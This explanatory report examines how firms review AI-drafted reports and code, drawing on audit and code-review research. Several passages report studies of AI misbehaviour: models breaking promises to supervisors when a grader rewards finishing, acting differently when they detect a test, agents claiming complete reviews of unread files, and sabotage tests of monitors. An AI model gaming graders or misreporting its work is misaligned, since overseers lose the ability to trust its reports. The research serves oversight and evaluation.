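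The required format had just changed, so firms couldn't simply copy the previous year's report, and the usual error rate may be lower. Errors were more common when the team finished close to the filing deadline. On average, teams finished about ten days before it. A typical reduction in that margin (one standard deviation) raised the likelihood of an error by about 15%, from around 8% to a little over 9%. The effect is modest, and most of the errors must have other causes.

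A misspelt word in an audit opinion may be a sign of how carefully the team reviewed everything else, even though it does no harm by itself. When the audit report contained an error, the odds that the company later had to make a small correction to its accounts were about three times as high. Report errors were not linked to more serious corrections, in which companies restate or revise earlier accounts. Partners whose reports had above-average error rates also seemed to have more small corrections among their other clients, though the evidence for this is weaker.

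*Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a staff guide from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, to finding the causes of poor audits, gives the example of a team that tested a client's controls too little. One cause was that the partner appeared to have relied heavily on a senior manager who was new to the team and did not know the company well. Senior members of the team also didn't know how to test that kind of control. The example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A partner who relies on an AI reviewer that the firm has never tested is in much the same position.

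The staff also wrote that they continued to see a high level of deficiencies. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that in 39% of the audits it examined, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

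However, few of the opinions seem to have been wrong. In the sample for *Audit Engagement Review*, only 1.2% of companies later withdrew and restated their accounts, and another 3.3% revised them less drastically. Defenders of the profession can reasonably argue that inspectors are mostly finding gaps in the evidence for correct conclusions. Critics can answer that companies restate their accounts only if somebody finds the error, which a weak audit makes less likely.

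Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. If 95% of companies prepare their accounts correctly, an auditor who signs everything unread will be right 95% of the time. A partner who approves all 300 claims in the market-entry report without reading them will be right about 99% of them. The accuracy of approved work is therefore weak evidence of how well it was reviewed, unless one also knows how accurate the drafts were.

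### Who looks at AI-written code

Software projects keep a public record of who reviewed each change, so researchers can count approvals given little thought. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes by AI agents in popular open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only AI reviewers looked at another 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

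The comparison with human work is less alarming. In projects where the researchers had changes by both agents and people, 29% of the AI changes and 35% of the human ones had no recorded review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI changes and 31% of the human ones. Much of the neglect therefore reflects the kind of project where agents work, not simply people ignoring changes they see an AI wrote.

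In these mixed projects, though, 26% of people's comments on AI changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human changes. An instruction like that may come from someone who has read the code carefully or from someone who has only seen that the test failed.

Who counts as a reviewer also matters. A developer who asks an agent for a change, reads the result and accepts it could be called an independent reviewer or an author approving their own work. In the data for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, that developer was the only person who looked at 40% of agents' changes, while 21.5% of human changes had no independent reviewer. AI changes had a higher or lower rate of independent review than human ones, depending on how the researchers classified that developer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of accepted changes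 written by a person together with an AI received no outside review or comment. Other developers may have assumed that the human co-author had checked them.

Before anyone signs an AI-written draft, a firm should settle whether the person who prompted the agent counts as the author or as a reviewer. A consultant who prompts an agent and reads its draft has done the first review, and the partner does the second. If the partner thinks of the consultant as the author while the consultant thinks of themselves as the reviewer, each may believe the draft has had one more check than it has.

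When people do discuss AI-written code, they seem to engage with it at least as much as with human code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on code by other people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI changes needed no more rounds than others, but drew about 9% more comments. Neither result covers changes that nobody discussed.

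That engagement may not last. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. The researchers interpret this as habituation, meaning reviewers got used to approving. Reviewers may also have learned which agents to trust and how to get better work out of them, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

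This is compatible with the finding in *3100 Opinions* that projects left far fewer AI changes unreviewed over time, because a project can review more of its changes while reading each one less closely. A record of approval doesn't show how closely anyone read the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) likewise warns against judging review only by whether the project eventually accepted the change.

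### More drafts than anyone can read

Suppose the partner has ten hours a week for review, and a proper check of a market-entry report takes 12 hours even with a good claim-to-source table. The partner can check about five reports in six weeks, while an agent can draft five in a morning. If the firm sends the partner ten reports a week and expects all of them back, the partner has one hour for each, or one minute per page.

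When partners don't have time to review every report carefully, the firm will tend to keep their approval but give up the careful review behind it. Everybody can see a backlog or a report that goes out without approval, but nobody can see that a partner spent one hour on a review instead of 12.

The company that He and colleagues followed is the best documented example. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people acting as reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and about half of all changes continued to get a human approval with no comment at all. Applying the percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 changes and the 310 that replaced them:

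| What human reviewers did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

Together, reviewers commented on two-thirds more changes than before, and the typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, so they had not become lazy. Nearly all of the extra changes were approved without comment or received no human review.

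AI reviewers covered part of the gap. The share of changes with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company saw no rise in reversed changes. But an AI reviewer's comments help only if somebody acts on them. In Zhong and colleagues' data, developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. Between 85% and 87% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. Developers may have been right to ignore many of those suggestions, but a busy developer can't know which ones to ignore without reading them.

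*Comprehension Audits* found that the most prolific accounts had the lowest rates of review. It identified 42 accounts that each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. People reviewed under 30% of these accounts' changes, compared with about 80% of ordinary changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for the prolific accounts was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were common. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell less, to about 40%.

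The same shift is happening inside the AI laboratories. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 its Claude models were leading 26% of the company's research and development work. Under Anthropic's definition, a person still supervises this work and approves the output, but doesn't have to understand it. The proposal's central argument is that approval without understanding is meaningless.

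A person who approves work they don't understand still answers for it, and so may insist on tests or outside checks. But they can't notice that the conclusion is wrong, which is what a client expects of a partner who signs.

### Limits on volume and time

The simplest response is to stop producing drafts that nobody has time to review. The partner would accept five market-entry reports in any six weeks, and the firm would not ask the agent for a sixth, even though leaving a cheap agent idle feels wasteful. An unread draft has no value to a client who is paying for checked work, and it adds to the pressure to sign the others quickly.

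An intake limit works only if people respect it. A consultant whose report has to wait three weeks may send it to the client as a "preliminary note" that needs no signature. For code, some advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and to monitor which code people no longer look at. A consulting firm could likewise allow unreviewed reports openly, with a label such as "AI draft, not reviewed". The client would then know what they were getting, which is better than a signature given after an hour's skimming.

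Companies should also watch what they reward. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for the number of accepted changes per engineer, which went up just as well when review became thinner. He and colleagues suggest also setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly.

A minimum time per item is another possible limit. Reading the market-entry report alone takes about two hours, so the firm's software could refuse an approval that comes ten minutes after the partner opened the file. This would stop the worst cases, but it wouldn't show that the partner had paid attention, because anyone can leave a document open during lunch. In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers came to take several times as long to respond, probably because the changes were waiting in a queue, while they wrote fewer comments. Long waits are therefore no evidence of careful reading, and the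 minimum should count only time spent in the document and its sources.

### Testing the people who sign

Planted errors can keep a reviewer alert, and a few are enough to expose a reviewer who has stopped looking. Someone who normally catches 60% of such errors would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time. Measuring a careful reviewer's catch rate takes many more. If a partner finds 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be 36–81%. If the partner finds 60 out of 100, the range narrows to 50–70%. No partner reviews enough market-entry reports for that, so the firm would have to pool results across reviewers or types of work.

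The results also depend on which errors the firm plants. A changed digit tests whether the partner compares figures with their sources, and a deleted paragraph about import licences tests whether they notice an omission. A partner may do well on the first and badly on the second. If an AI makes up the errors, it may produce ones that an AI reviewer finds easily and a person doesn't, or the reverse.

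*Comprehension Audits* describes two related ideas by Chan and colleagues for AI laboratories. In the first, a laboratory tells an AI to try to sabotage the laboratory's research, to see whether the monitoring systems would catch it. In the second, the laboratory takes faults discovered later and records how much human and automated review each one had received. A consulting firm could easily do the second by looking up, after every correction a client requests, who approved the claim, how long they spent on it and whether they had opened the source.

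Telling whether a partner really checked a report requires records of the review. For every approved report, the firm could record which sources the partner opened, what changes they asked the drafter to make and which errors surfaced later. Suppose each report contains three false claims and a partner who is really checking catches 60% of false claims. A report would then pass with no corrections only about 6% of the time, and five in a row would be almost impossible.

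If the drafter improves until only one report in ten contains a false claim, even a perfect reviewer will change nothing in most reports. The firm then can't use the record of changes to distinguish a careful partner from one who signs without reading, so it needs to plant errors and see who catches them. Reviewers who know that the firm counts their changes may also start to request trivial ones, such as moving a comma, which don't show whether they checked facts such as the tariff.

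Even so, records over time can show a change in one person's habits. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) used software to compare the comments code reviewers wrote early and late in their experience with AI code changes. The style of their comments changed as their approval rate rose. A simple classifier based on that change scored 0.74 out of 1 at recognising habituated reviewers, compared with 0.59 for one based on more basic language features. That is accurate enough to suggest who might need a break or a lighter load, but too inaccurate to be a fair basis for discipline. The partner error rates in *Audit Engagement Review* suggest that records of the errors a reviewer missed can also give some information about that reviewer's other work.

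The most demanding test is to ask the signer to explain the work. In the proposed comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of AI research and call in the people responsible at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, those people answer questions about what the work does, why they did it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must answer adequately on each important aspect. If they can't, the laboratory may not release anything that depends on the work until they have fixed this.

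The experts would examine only a sample. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. No laboratory has tried the proposal yet. People could cram for the meeting, so the proposal calls for short notice.

Before a market-entry report goes out, a consulting firm could have a colleague spend ten minutes asking the partner which five claims the recommendation depends on, where the import tariff came from, and what would change the conclusion. A partner who has only skimmed the report will struggle with the second question. One who answers all three may still be wrong about the tariff, since a person can understand a false claim. The questions test whether the partner reviewed the report, but someone still has to open the source to check the tariff.

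## What works only because the junior is a person

A partner who reviews a junior's report benefits from things that happen outside the review. The junior knew someone would check the work and probably took more care because of it. The partner can question the junior, has seen the junior's earlier reports, and can expect the notes on this report to improve the next one. In ten years, the junior may be reviewing reports too. With an AI drafter, the partner gets only part of each benefit and usually has to arrange for it.

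### Expecting a check

Auditors who expect a review pay more attention to evidence against their own conclusion, as Tan (1995) found in *Effects of Expectations, Prior Involvement, and Review Awareness on Memory*. They do this before the reviewer opens the file, so expecting a review also improves work the reviewer never reads.

The form of a review affects how well auditors work. In *Electronic versus face-to-face review*, Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield (2004) compared auditors who expected to discuss their work face to face with those who expected an electronic review or none. Those who expected a meeting felt more accountable, made better judgments and relied less on the previous year's papers, though they worked less efficiently. Those who expected an electronic review generally did no better than those who expected none. In *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper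 documentation*, Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel found that electronic reviewers failed to recognise that the documentation was poorer, and made worse judgments as a result. Electronic review was fairly new at the time, and auditors may take it more seriously now.

Part of the effect is probably deterrence, which a small inspection game can explain. Suppose a junior can spend two hours tracing thirty invoices, or tick the boxes without looking. The senior can redo part of the test or sign without checking. A junior who gets caught loses pay, reputation and prospects worth 40 hours of work. If the senior checks with probability *p*, a junior who skips the test saves two hours and loses 40*p* hours on average. The junior is better off doing the work if

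p > 2 / 40 = 5%.

Redoing one in twenty of a junior's papers, chosen at random, can be enough to keep the junior honest on the rest. If the check exposes a skipped test only half the time, the senior must redo one in ten to deter the junior equally well.

Seniors are also tempted to skip checks, because checking honest work wastes time. Suppose a check takes 15 minutes and catching a skipped test saves five hours. Checking then saves time overall only if juniors skip more than 5% of tests (0.25 / 5). In the game's only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing course, seniors check 5% of papers and juniors skip 5% of tests. A harsher penalty doesn't reduce the skipping, because seniors respond by checking less. A firm can avoid this by fixing the rate of checks in advance, so that seniors keep checking even when everything looks fine.

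An AI drafter has no pay or prospects to lose, so the 40 hours in the formula become zero, and no rate of checking is high enough to deter careless work. When the partner checks 30 of the 300 claims in the market-entry report, the check does not make the other 270 more reliable.

Checks can still change how an AI behaves if the results feed its training. In reinforcement learning, a grader (often an automated one) scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the job well, or it may learn to work out what the grader scores highly. Nobody can tell which it has learned while the grader rewards good work.

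Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took saved versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Each copy then got coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copies broke the promise at these rates:

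| Version of the model | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promises more often than the early one when honesty was rewarded, and far less often when it wasn't. On neutral matters of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. These results show that more training can make good behaviour depend more on what the grader rewards. The rates themselves come from intermediate versions of an old model, so they don't describe the drafter a firm would use today.

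Training only partly substitutes for deterrence. If graders compare figures with sources but never look for omissions, the training won't teach a model to look for them either. A junior may also tailor a paper to the reviewer, but can't know which invoices the senior will redo. A consulting firm also usually buys its model from another company, so its partners' corrections may never be used to train it.

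The partner could write in the instructions that someone will open every source, which is easy but unreliable. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or take it for a test. Mentioning a grader can also backfire. When one late version was asked for a random odd number, it noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, warns that honesty of this kind may disappear if the model realises that nobody is monitoring it.

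### Volunteering a doubt

A junior often knows about weaknesses that the file doesn't show. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 10* (2010), an earlier version of AS 1201, requires each team member to raise any disagreement or concern they believe is significant to the financial statements or the audit report, however it arose. Supervisors must also explain the purpose of each procedure and anything that could affect it, which makes it easier for a junior to recognise a problem.

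Whether people speak up depends partly on how their office treats errors. Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, gave more than 190 auditors in Germany a case in which they find a serious error after the detailed review but before the client publishes its accounts. Reporting it at that point is awkward because it also exposes the supervisors who passed the file. In some versions of the case, the office treated errors as something to learn from, and in others it expected people to get everything right the first time and blamed those who didn't.

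The auditors' willingness to report a colleague's error averaged 8.91 on a scale up to 10 in the open office and 7.86 in the blaming one. For their own errors, the office climate made no significant difference (8.65 and 8.80). In the main experiment the climate mattered only for mechanical errors, but in a pilot with 176 other auditors it mattered more for conceptual ones, so the difference between error types may not be reliable. The auditors were also only saying what they would do, and a third of them gave the highest possible answer, so real reporting is probably less common.

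An AI drafter has no colleagues to protect or supervisor to embarrass, so the partner can demand a list of doubts with every draft. But the list may leave out what matters most. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, many agents claimed a complete review when they had left files unread, whereas an honest junior would mention the unread files first.

A junior can also notice mistakes after finishing the work. They may remember on the train home that one invoice looked odd, and Gold and colleagues point out that auditors often reread their own files for other reasons and notice mistakes. The AI normally stops working on the draft when the session ends. The partner can start a new session and ask for errors in the draft, but must remember to do so, and any suspicion about that invoice will not carry over.

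### Questioning the drafter

A partner who asks a junior "Why did you use this table?" may hear that the newer one leaves out imports, which is easy to check. An awkward pause can be just as useful, because it may mean the junior had no good reason. An AI will usually give a fluent answer whether or not there was a good reason. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a model's explanation need not describe how it reached its answer. People also make up reasons afterwards, but a junior at least remembers doing the work.

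Zhang and colleagues worked out when questions can nevertheless justify accepting an AI's claim. Under their rules, an answer counts as evidence only if it leads to a check that a false claim would have a known chance of failing, whatever the AI replies. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the reviewer does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes the check as performed is then at most

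r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The reviewer starts with a score of 1, divides it by *r* after every pass, and rejects the claim after any failure. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, the reviewer accepts the claim only if the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. This limit holds even if the AI adapts its answers to the earlier questions.

Suppose each check would expose a false claim at least half the time and the reviewer performs 90% of checks correctly. Then *r* is 0.55. Five passes bring the score to 19.9, just short of 20, so the reviewer needs six. But each extra check could also wrongly reject a true claim. Even if the AI answers every question well, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9^6, or 53%, chance of surviving six checks. The real chance may be higher, because a true claim can still pass a check that the reviewer performs incorrectly.

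The catch rate is hard to know. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that an AI claims has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks one at random. If one of 100 requirements fails, each draw has a 1% chance of finding it. Reaching a score of 20 would take 299 random draws, so the organiser would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

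Even that calculation is rarely possible for a market-entry report. The partner can ask whether the recommendation still holds if growth is slower and rerun the forecast, but nobody knows how often a bad report would fail that test, so the formula can't certify the report. The partner can still learn a useful habit from it, which is to use an explanation to decide what to check next, never as a check in itself. For example, asking to see the row and heading a figure came from is better than asking whether the junior is sure about it.

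The partner can also ask a second AI to argue the opposite case. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which judges who heard two advisers argue for opposite answers were more accurate than judges who questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with people, many errors arose because the single adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Most AI drafters are right far more than half the time, so the benefit in practice may be smaller. Zhang and colleagues also simulated their own method, with one AI questioning another and no people involved. Answers left unrevised after questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

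### A record that belongs to one person

Supervisors can check a skilled junior less closely because a person changes slowly. A staff auditor who was careful in March will probably be careful in June, and one who understands revenue can usually make a sensible start on inventory.

Reviewers don't always know the junior whose work they check. *Coaching Today's Auditors* cites a finding that people who were not on the engagement the year before work about half of an audit team's hours. But the firm still has these people's ratings and can ask their previous managers about them.

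An AI's record belongs to a particular version of a model. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version from the same training run under identical conditions, and one broke its promise 40% of the time and the other 87%. A user would have seen the same product name on both. If a firm has spent 176 hours auditing 352 clean drafts to justify lighter review, a new version could make most of that evidence obsolete.

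A firm's own test material is still useful when a new version of the AI replaces the old one. Suppose the firm keeps 500 questions from old reports whose answers people have checked, such as the tariff on a product at a given date. It can put all 500 to the new version overnight and let software compare most of the answers. If the new version gets every one right, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably below 0.6%. For routine facts, this test is a good substitute for a track record and takes much less work than building a new one. It doesn't work well for judgments, such as whether a market can support a third supplier, because those have no answer key. A firm that can choose when to switch versions should run the test first.

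An unfamiliar task is harder to prepare for. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes AI agents that reviewed statistical analyses. They could verify whether a profile likelihood, a curve showing how well the data pin down an unknown quantity, was computed correctly, but could not judge whether the analysts had drawn a sound conclusion from a flat curve. These skills tend to go together in a person, so a manager who saw the first would reasonably assume some of the second. The agents were reviewers, and other models or set-ups may have different gaps.

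A junior who is out of their depth also tends to slow down, ask questions or look worried, but an AI in the same position writes as fluently as ever. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) advises users to rely freely on a model only for the kinds of work it has already shown it does well. For the partner, that means treating the first report on a new country or kind of product as the work of a new drafter, even if the model has written fifty other reports.

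### Notes that teach

Review notes are supposed to improve the next draft, and reviewers put more effort into them when they expect to see that draft. In the experiment for *Coaching Today's Auditors*, researchers told some audit seniors that the drafter would probably return to the same client next year, and told others that this was unlikely. They also varied whether the drafter worked in the senior's own office or abroad. Two former audit managers rated each set of notes for how much effort the senior had put into developing the drafter.

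Seniors expected to benefit more from coaching a drafter who would return than one who would not (6.83 against 5.89 out of 10), and they felt closer to a drafter from their own office. Seniors who expected more benefit or felt closer to the drafter tended to write more instructive notes. But no senior's notes scored 8 or more out of 10, even though the seniors had nothing else to do during the experiment.

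Juniors may not notice that they are being taught. Ater, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) surveyed 215 auditors for *Audit roles and the review process* and concluded that drafters don't seem to see their own development as a main goal of review. Most auditors at every level preferred to discuss notes face to face. Reviewers were more likely than drafters to think this helped people learn, while drafters liked it mainly because it saved messages back and forth.

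An AI won't learn from a note on one draft unless somebody carries the lesson over to the next. The simplest way to do that is to keep a file of written instructions. After finding that the €410 million figure covered ordinary bicycles too, the partner could add "When citing a table, quote its heading and units." The AI can apply that rule to every consultant's drafts the next morning, whereas a junior who gets a note is the only one who learns from it, and may forget it.

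*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do, and found them writing down knowledge they had kept in their heads, to give AI context and standards. This may also help human juniors, since they can read what the developers write.

However, a rule covers only the cases its writer thought of. A junior who learns to read headings may start reading footnotes and dates without being told to, and an AI may or may not do the same. Rules also pile up, go out of date and contradict one another. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, recommends treating instruction files like software, with their own review and automatic checks for faults. The partner then has one more document to review, though a mistake in it is worth finding because it affects every draft.

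Some AI tools also store notes from one session for later ones. This saves the partner from writing the rule, but the tool may store the wrong lesson. After the partner rejects the bicycle figure, the tool might store "Do not use the statistics office" when the problem was an unread heading. The partner should read the stored notes, just as a senior might ask a junior to repeat an instruction in their own words.

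Retraining can change a model's habits more deeply, but it needs many corrected examples, and a firm that writes five market-entry reports a year doesn't have them. The result is also harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only a model's estimate of what graders reward in particular settings. And retraining produces a new version of the model, so the firm has to rerun its tests.

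Of the three substitutes, written instructions are the best for most firms because people can read and correct them. Firms may still lose one benefit of coaching. Seniors who coached more also found more errors, and if that is partly because they wrote probing questions, a partner who just types "fix the tariff" may review less well.

### Where reviewers come from

Firms have long relied on juniors learning to review by drafting first. Audit juniors had begun to lose this practice at drafting before AI could write a working paper. According to *The effect of off-site audit work on the judgment quality* (2016), firms were sending basic tasks to service centres, which did up to 20% of the core audit work in some cases. A senior official at the PCAOB complained that novices were missing the "basic blocking and tackling".

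The same study tested whether drafting helps people review, and the answer was less clear than the profession might expect. Sixty-seven accounting students stood in for new auditors. Half prepared a working paper on a company's investments, and half reviewed a finished one. They all then reviewed another company's papers, in which the researchers had planted five mechanical errors and three conceptual ones. Some worked alone, and others sat with a person playing an audit manager, who they knew would not review their work.

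| Average mechanical errors found, out of five | Working alone | With a manager in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed first | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Prepared first | 0.26 | 1.14 |

Preparing a paper helped only when the manager was there, and even then it didn't help with conceptual errors. The students in every group found few errors, and about 23 minutes of practice is much less than two years of drafting, so a longer test might show a larger benefit. There is also little evidence about current technology. In *Reviewing the literature on audit teams*, Cameran, Ditillo and Pettinicchio found 79 relevant studies published from 1999 to 2023, of which seven dealt with the impact of technology.

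In a more recent randomised trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar software library. One group had an AI assistant and the other wrote the code by hand. On a quiz about the library afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers work. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

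How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more on a quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The researchers did not assign people to these styles, so the stronger engineers may have chosen to ask questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, and the engineers who delegated might have caught up with more practice.

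Once juniors draft with AI, it is harder to judge from their reports what they can do. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Programmers who use AI to replace practice can produce work that looks the same as the work of those who use it to get more out of practice. Yao found patterns consistent with AI-free qualifying tests screening out the first group and admitting the second. Yao had to infer AI use from signs such as more correct first attempts, so the classification is uncertain. Still, a firm takes a risk if it promotes juniors to reviewers based only on AI-assisted drafts, and an occasional test without AI would reduce that risk.

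Reviewers don't necessarily need to spend years drafting by hand first. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, argues that checking an AI's proof takes the competence that studying with AI is least likely to build. A student who can recite a definition but can't use it may struggle to check a proof that depends on it. But the paper's argument doesn't require students to build that competence by writing proofs unaided. Experience alone isn't enough, since *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* found that seniority does not reliably make people good at AI-assisted development. It treats the skill as one people can learn through training.

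*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* proposes teaching people to check AI output against known answers, under time pressure and with feedback. It also recommends regular practice without AI, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests software that gives juniors tasks just beyond their current ability and withdraws the AI's help as they improve. A firm that adopted these proposals would be testing them on its own staff.

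In the three weeks it takes to write one market-entry report, a junior could review dozens of AI-written chapters with known errors and find out after each one what they had missed. That would probably teach them to recognise a wrong unit or a misread table, but it may not teach them that customs guidance exists or which industry surveys are unreliable. People tend to learn those things by looking for facts themselves. A sensible firm would have its juniors both review AI-written chapters and write reports, even though the reports they write cost more than the AI's.

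### Tests that no employee would accept

Human juniors also have weaknesses as drafters. They get tired, and they check the last invoice at night less carefully than the first one in the morning. Gold and colleagues cite research on auditors who sign off procedures they haven't performed, and some evidence that audit seniors rarely see an ethical problem in keeping quiet about their own errors. Fixing a mistake can put a junior over the time budget or hurt their next evaluation. An AI may also report work it hasn't done, but a firm can investigate an AI far more freely than a person.

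A partner can have an AI research the import tariff five times from scratch, in separate sessions. Asking a junior to do this would be insulting, and by the second attempt the junior would just repeat the first answer. If four sessions give 6% and one gives 2%, at least one is wrong and the partner knows where to look. Even if all five agree, the AI may have misread the same table each time.

The partner can also copy the drafter and change one thing. Højmark and colleagues did this by training two copies of a model on opposite beliefs, which nobody could do to an employee. A consulting firm can do something similar without training by giving two sessions the same sources and question, but telling one that the client's chief executive is eager to enter the market and the other that the chief executive is doubtful. If the recommendations differ consistently over several runs, the drafter is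 leaning towards what the client wants to hear. A junior who received both briefs would recognise the test immediately.

Finally, the firm can plant errors in the drafter's sources. It might give an AI an old assignment with one table relabelled, or two documents that contradict each other, and check whether the AI points out the problem in its draft. It can repeat the same test with every new version of the AI and every change to its instructions. Employees would resent such traps in their daily work and would remember them.

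These tests can mislead because, as Anthropic cautions, a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they openly stated a conflict between user and grader. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. A real assignment with one altered source is therefore a better test than an invented assignment with an obvious trap.

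Copying also spreads mistakes. A junior who misunderstands the licence rule gets only their own reports wrong, but a model with the same misunderstanding may repeat it in every report the firm writes about imported bicycles. Once someone finds the error, though, the firm can search all of those reports for it the same afternoon.
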